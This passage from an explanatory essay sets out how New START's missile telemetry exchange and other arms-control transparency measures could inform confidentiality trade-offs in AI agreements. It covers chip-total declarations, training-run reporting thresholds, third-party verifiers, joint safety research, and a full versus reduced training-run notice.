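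A state that might later share the data from a missile flight had to announce the radio frequencies beforehand and leave the signals unencrypted. It could encrypt the signals from its other flights. Each year a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, decided how many of the previous year's flights to exchange, up to a limit of five. Each state then chose which of its own flights to share, and both handed over their recordings at the same time, with instructions for reading them. The rules, in an annex published by the United States Government, excluded data from re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads.

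In every decision from 2012 to 2019, the Bilateral Consultative Commission had each side share data from one missile flight. The other side's analysts received that missile's acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times. They could also have picked up signals from any other flight that its owner had left unencrypted in case it wanted to share the data, but without the instructions for interpreting them.

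The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that cutting the exchange to one flight reduced whatever transparency it would have offered. The complaint is fair, since a state could pick a routine test of an old missile and reveal nothing about a new one. But the small number made compliance easier to check, because each side knew it was owed exactly one recording and could tell whether it had arrived. If the recording was incomplete, the sender had to explain why or supply another.

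The arrangement was also easy to stop. After Russia stopped meeting its obligations under New START in 2023, the United States withheld its detailed data in March, and on 1 June it stopped providing telemetry, allowing inspections and sending daily notifications. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by then. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States kept publishing its overall totals twice a year. The association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (2023) reported that the United States also kept warning Russia of missile launches under separate agreements and described its steps as reversible.

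### Saying less about AI

A state that doesn't want to publish its chip total could give a range. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020), in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, proposed something similar for missiles at sea. The United States and Russia would exchange confidential totals that don't show what any particular ship carries. If a state with 520,000 chips declares "between 500,000 and one million", cautious planners abroad will assume a million. The state could also buy another 480,000 without changing its declaration.

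A reporting threshold hides small projects. Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unmonitored, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and ban larger ones. Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, so monitors would miss the runs that come closest to qualifying.

Delaying disclosure protects a project while it is most vulnerable. A government that reports a training run three months after it ends doesn't help anyone sabotage the site during the run. But a late report gives no warning, and a rival that fears a surprise wants to know before the model exists. Acton and colleagues concluded that notices of missile launches would help spies little, because states already watch for launches. Satellites can't see a training run begin, so spies would learn more from early notice of a run than from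 notice of a launch. As a compromise, a government could announce on the first day only that a large run has started, and send the details later.

Developers can report test results without describing the tests, which keeps the questions written by specialists secret. But a rival government then can't judge how good the tests were, whereas an outside analyst could judge the tests OpenAI published for o1-preview. The two governments could agree on the test in advance, although developers could then train their models to pass it.

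A third party could see everything and pass on only its finding, as Coe and Vaynman suggested. It might be a joint commission like the one for New START, or a team from neutral countries like the OPCW's. It would need the option of answering "we couldn't tell" as well as "yes" or "no". Otherwise, a state that blocked its inspectors might get the same answer as an honest one. Neither government could check the finding for itself, however, and one that was told "no" without the evidence may struggle to convince its allies. The third party would also attract spies, as the OPCW did in 2018.

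Limiting what the third party stores reduces what spies can steal from it and addresses Daley's worry that better software will extract more from old records. Inspectors could read documents on the host's machines and delete their notes once they have issued a finding. But nobody could then reopen the case with better methods or new suspicions, and investigators settled what had happened at Sverdlovsk only years after the outbreak. The host could keep the originals under seal and give the third party a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any changes, but the host could still claim to have lost the originals.

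States can also begin with small exchanges and stop if the other side doesn't reciprocate. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley. The first two possible measures on the workshop's list, crisis hotlines and incident sharing, most resemble the channel Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026. The paper notes that such measures can start small, are easy to modify or drop, and suit states that don't want to reveal much. But a state can drop them just when its rival most needs them. Even that can be useful, according to War on the Rocks, because a break from an established habit can serve as an early warning.

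### Which safety research exposes least

Governments could also cooperate on research instead of reporting on their own programmes. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety research by what a rival could gain from joint work on them.

| Area | What a rival could gain | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Knowledge of the other side's chips and site security; a chance to plant a flaw and fake compliance later | Choose methods that don't depend on the design of the chip; publish the code and pay people who find flaws |
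| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Little, because they mostly write down what both sides know | Leave out detailed security practices |
| Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster | Tools and computing power for its own models; details of national systems | Start with general testing software, which Britain and Singapore already publish |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do | Ways to draw out a model's full abilities; expert knowledge of weapons or hacking; access to the models | Start with tests for false or biased answers |

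They favour the first two areas, but don't think rivals should necessarily avoid the others. They ranked the areas by reasoning about each one, since nobody has measured the leaks, and they did not try to compare the benefits.

Protocols are safe largely because they contain only common knowledge, so writing them doesn't reveal how strong either side is. They can still be useful. A shared definition of an incident would fill a gap in the 2026 channel, and the two governments could agree on one without describing an actual incident.

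### A notice in two versions

To illustrate the trade, suppose a government notifies a rival of the training run from the earlier calculation, which used 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 90 days. It could send either of these notices.

| | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| **Sent** | One week before training starts, with test results added later | On 30 September |
| **Developer and site** | Company name and address of the site | "A developer on our territory" |
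| **Dates** | 1 March to 29 May | "Ended between April and June" |
| **Size** | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | "Between 10<sup>26</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP" |
| **Tests for dangerous abilities** | Names of the tests and all scores | "Below the agreed limit", confirmed by a third-country body |
| **Protection of the weights** | Description of the measures | "Meets the agreed standard" |
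| **Questions to** | A named duty officer | The same duty officer |

From the full version, a rival could infer:

- that the engineers kept the chips about 35% busy, which shows how well they run a large site
- how many of the country's other chips were free for different work during those months, if it knows the national total
- where and when the finished weights would first exist, which would help a thief or a saboteur
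- roughly when to expect the product, and which abilities it still lacks
- which security measures a thief would have to defeat.

The reduced version gives away much less. If the run could have lasted anywhere from a month to a year, the rival can infer only that the site had between about 9,000 and 330,000 chips, assuming the same 35%. The rival also learns that someone in the country can complete a run of this size, and that a body the rival has accepted saw the test results. The notice arrives four months after the run ended, which is almost as long as DeepSeek took to follow o1-preview.

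Secrecy also depends on what the rival already knows. If the rival has used satellites to find sites able to do such a run and found only one, it can work out the location and probably the company. Over several years, a move from one size range to the next would show how fast the country's projects were growing.

The Daily Signal's objection to the single missile recording applies more strongly here. The reduced notice covers one run and doesn't rule out others, so it won't reassure a planner who fears a secret run ten times larger. War on the Rocks criticizes confidence-building measures more broadly, arguing that negotiating them can become an end in itself. A government could file reduced notices for years and treat the filing itself as an achievement.

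The critics are right that the reduced notice can't reassure a rival about overall strength, but it can help expose cheating. If both governments have promised to report every run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a defector or a stolen file that reveals an unreported run proves a broken promise. Today the same evidence wouldn't prove that. Acton and colleagues reached a similar position on stocks of nuclear material, where they thought full verification was impossible. They wrote that China and the United States would have to decide whether they were better off with information they couldn't verify.

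States could also combine the two versions. The third-country body would hold the full notice, and the rival would receive the reduced one. If the rival had doubts, it could ask the body to release a single line of the full notice, such as the dates, but the rival would have to release the same line from one of its own notices in return.
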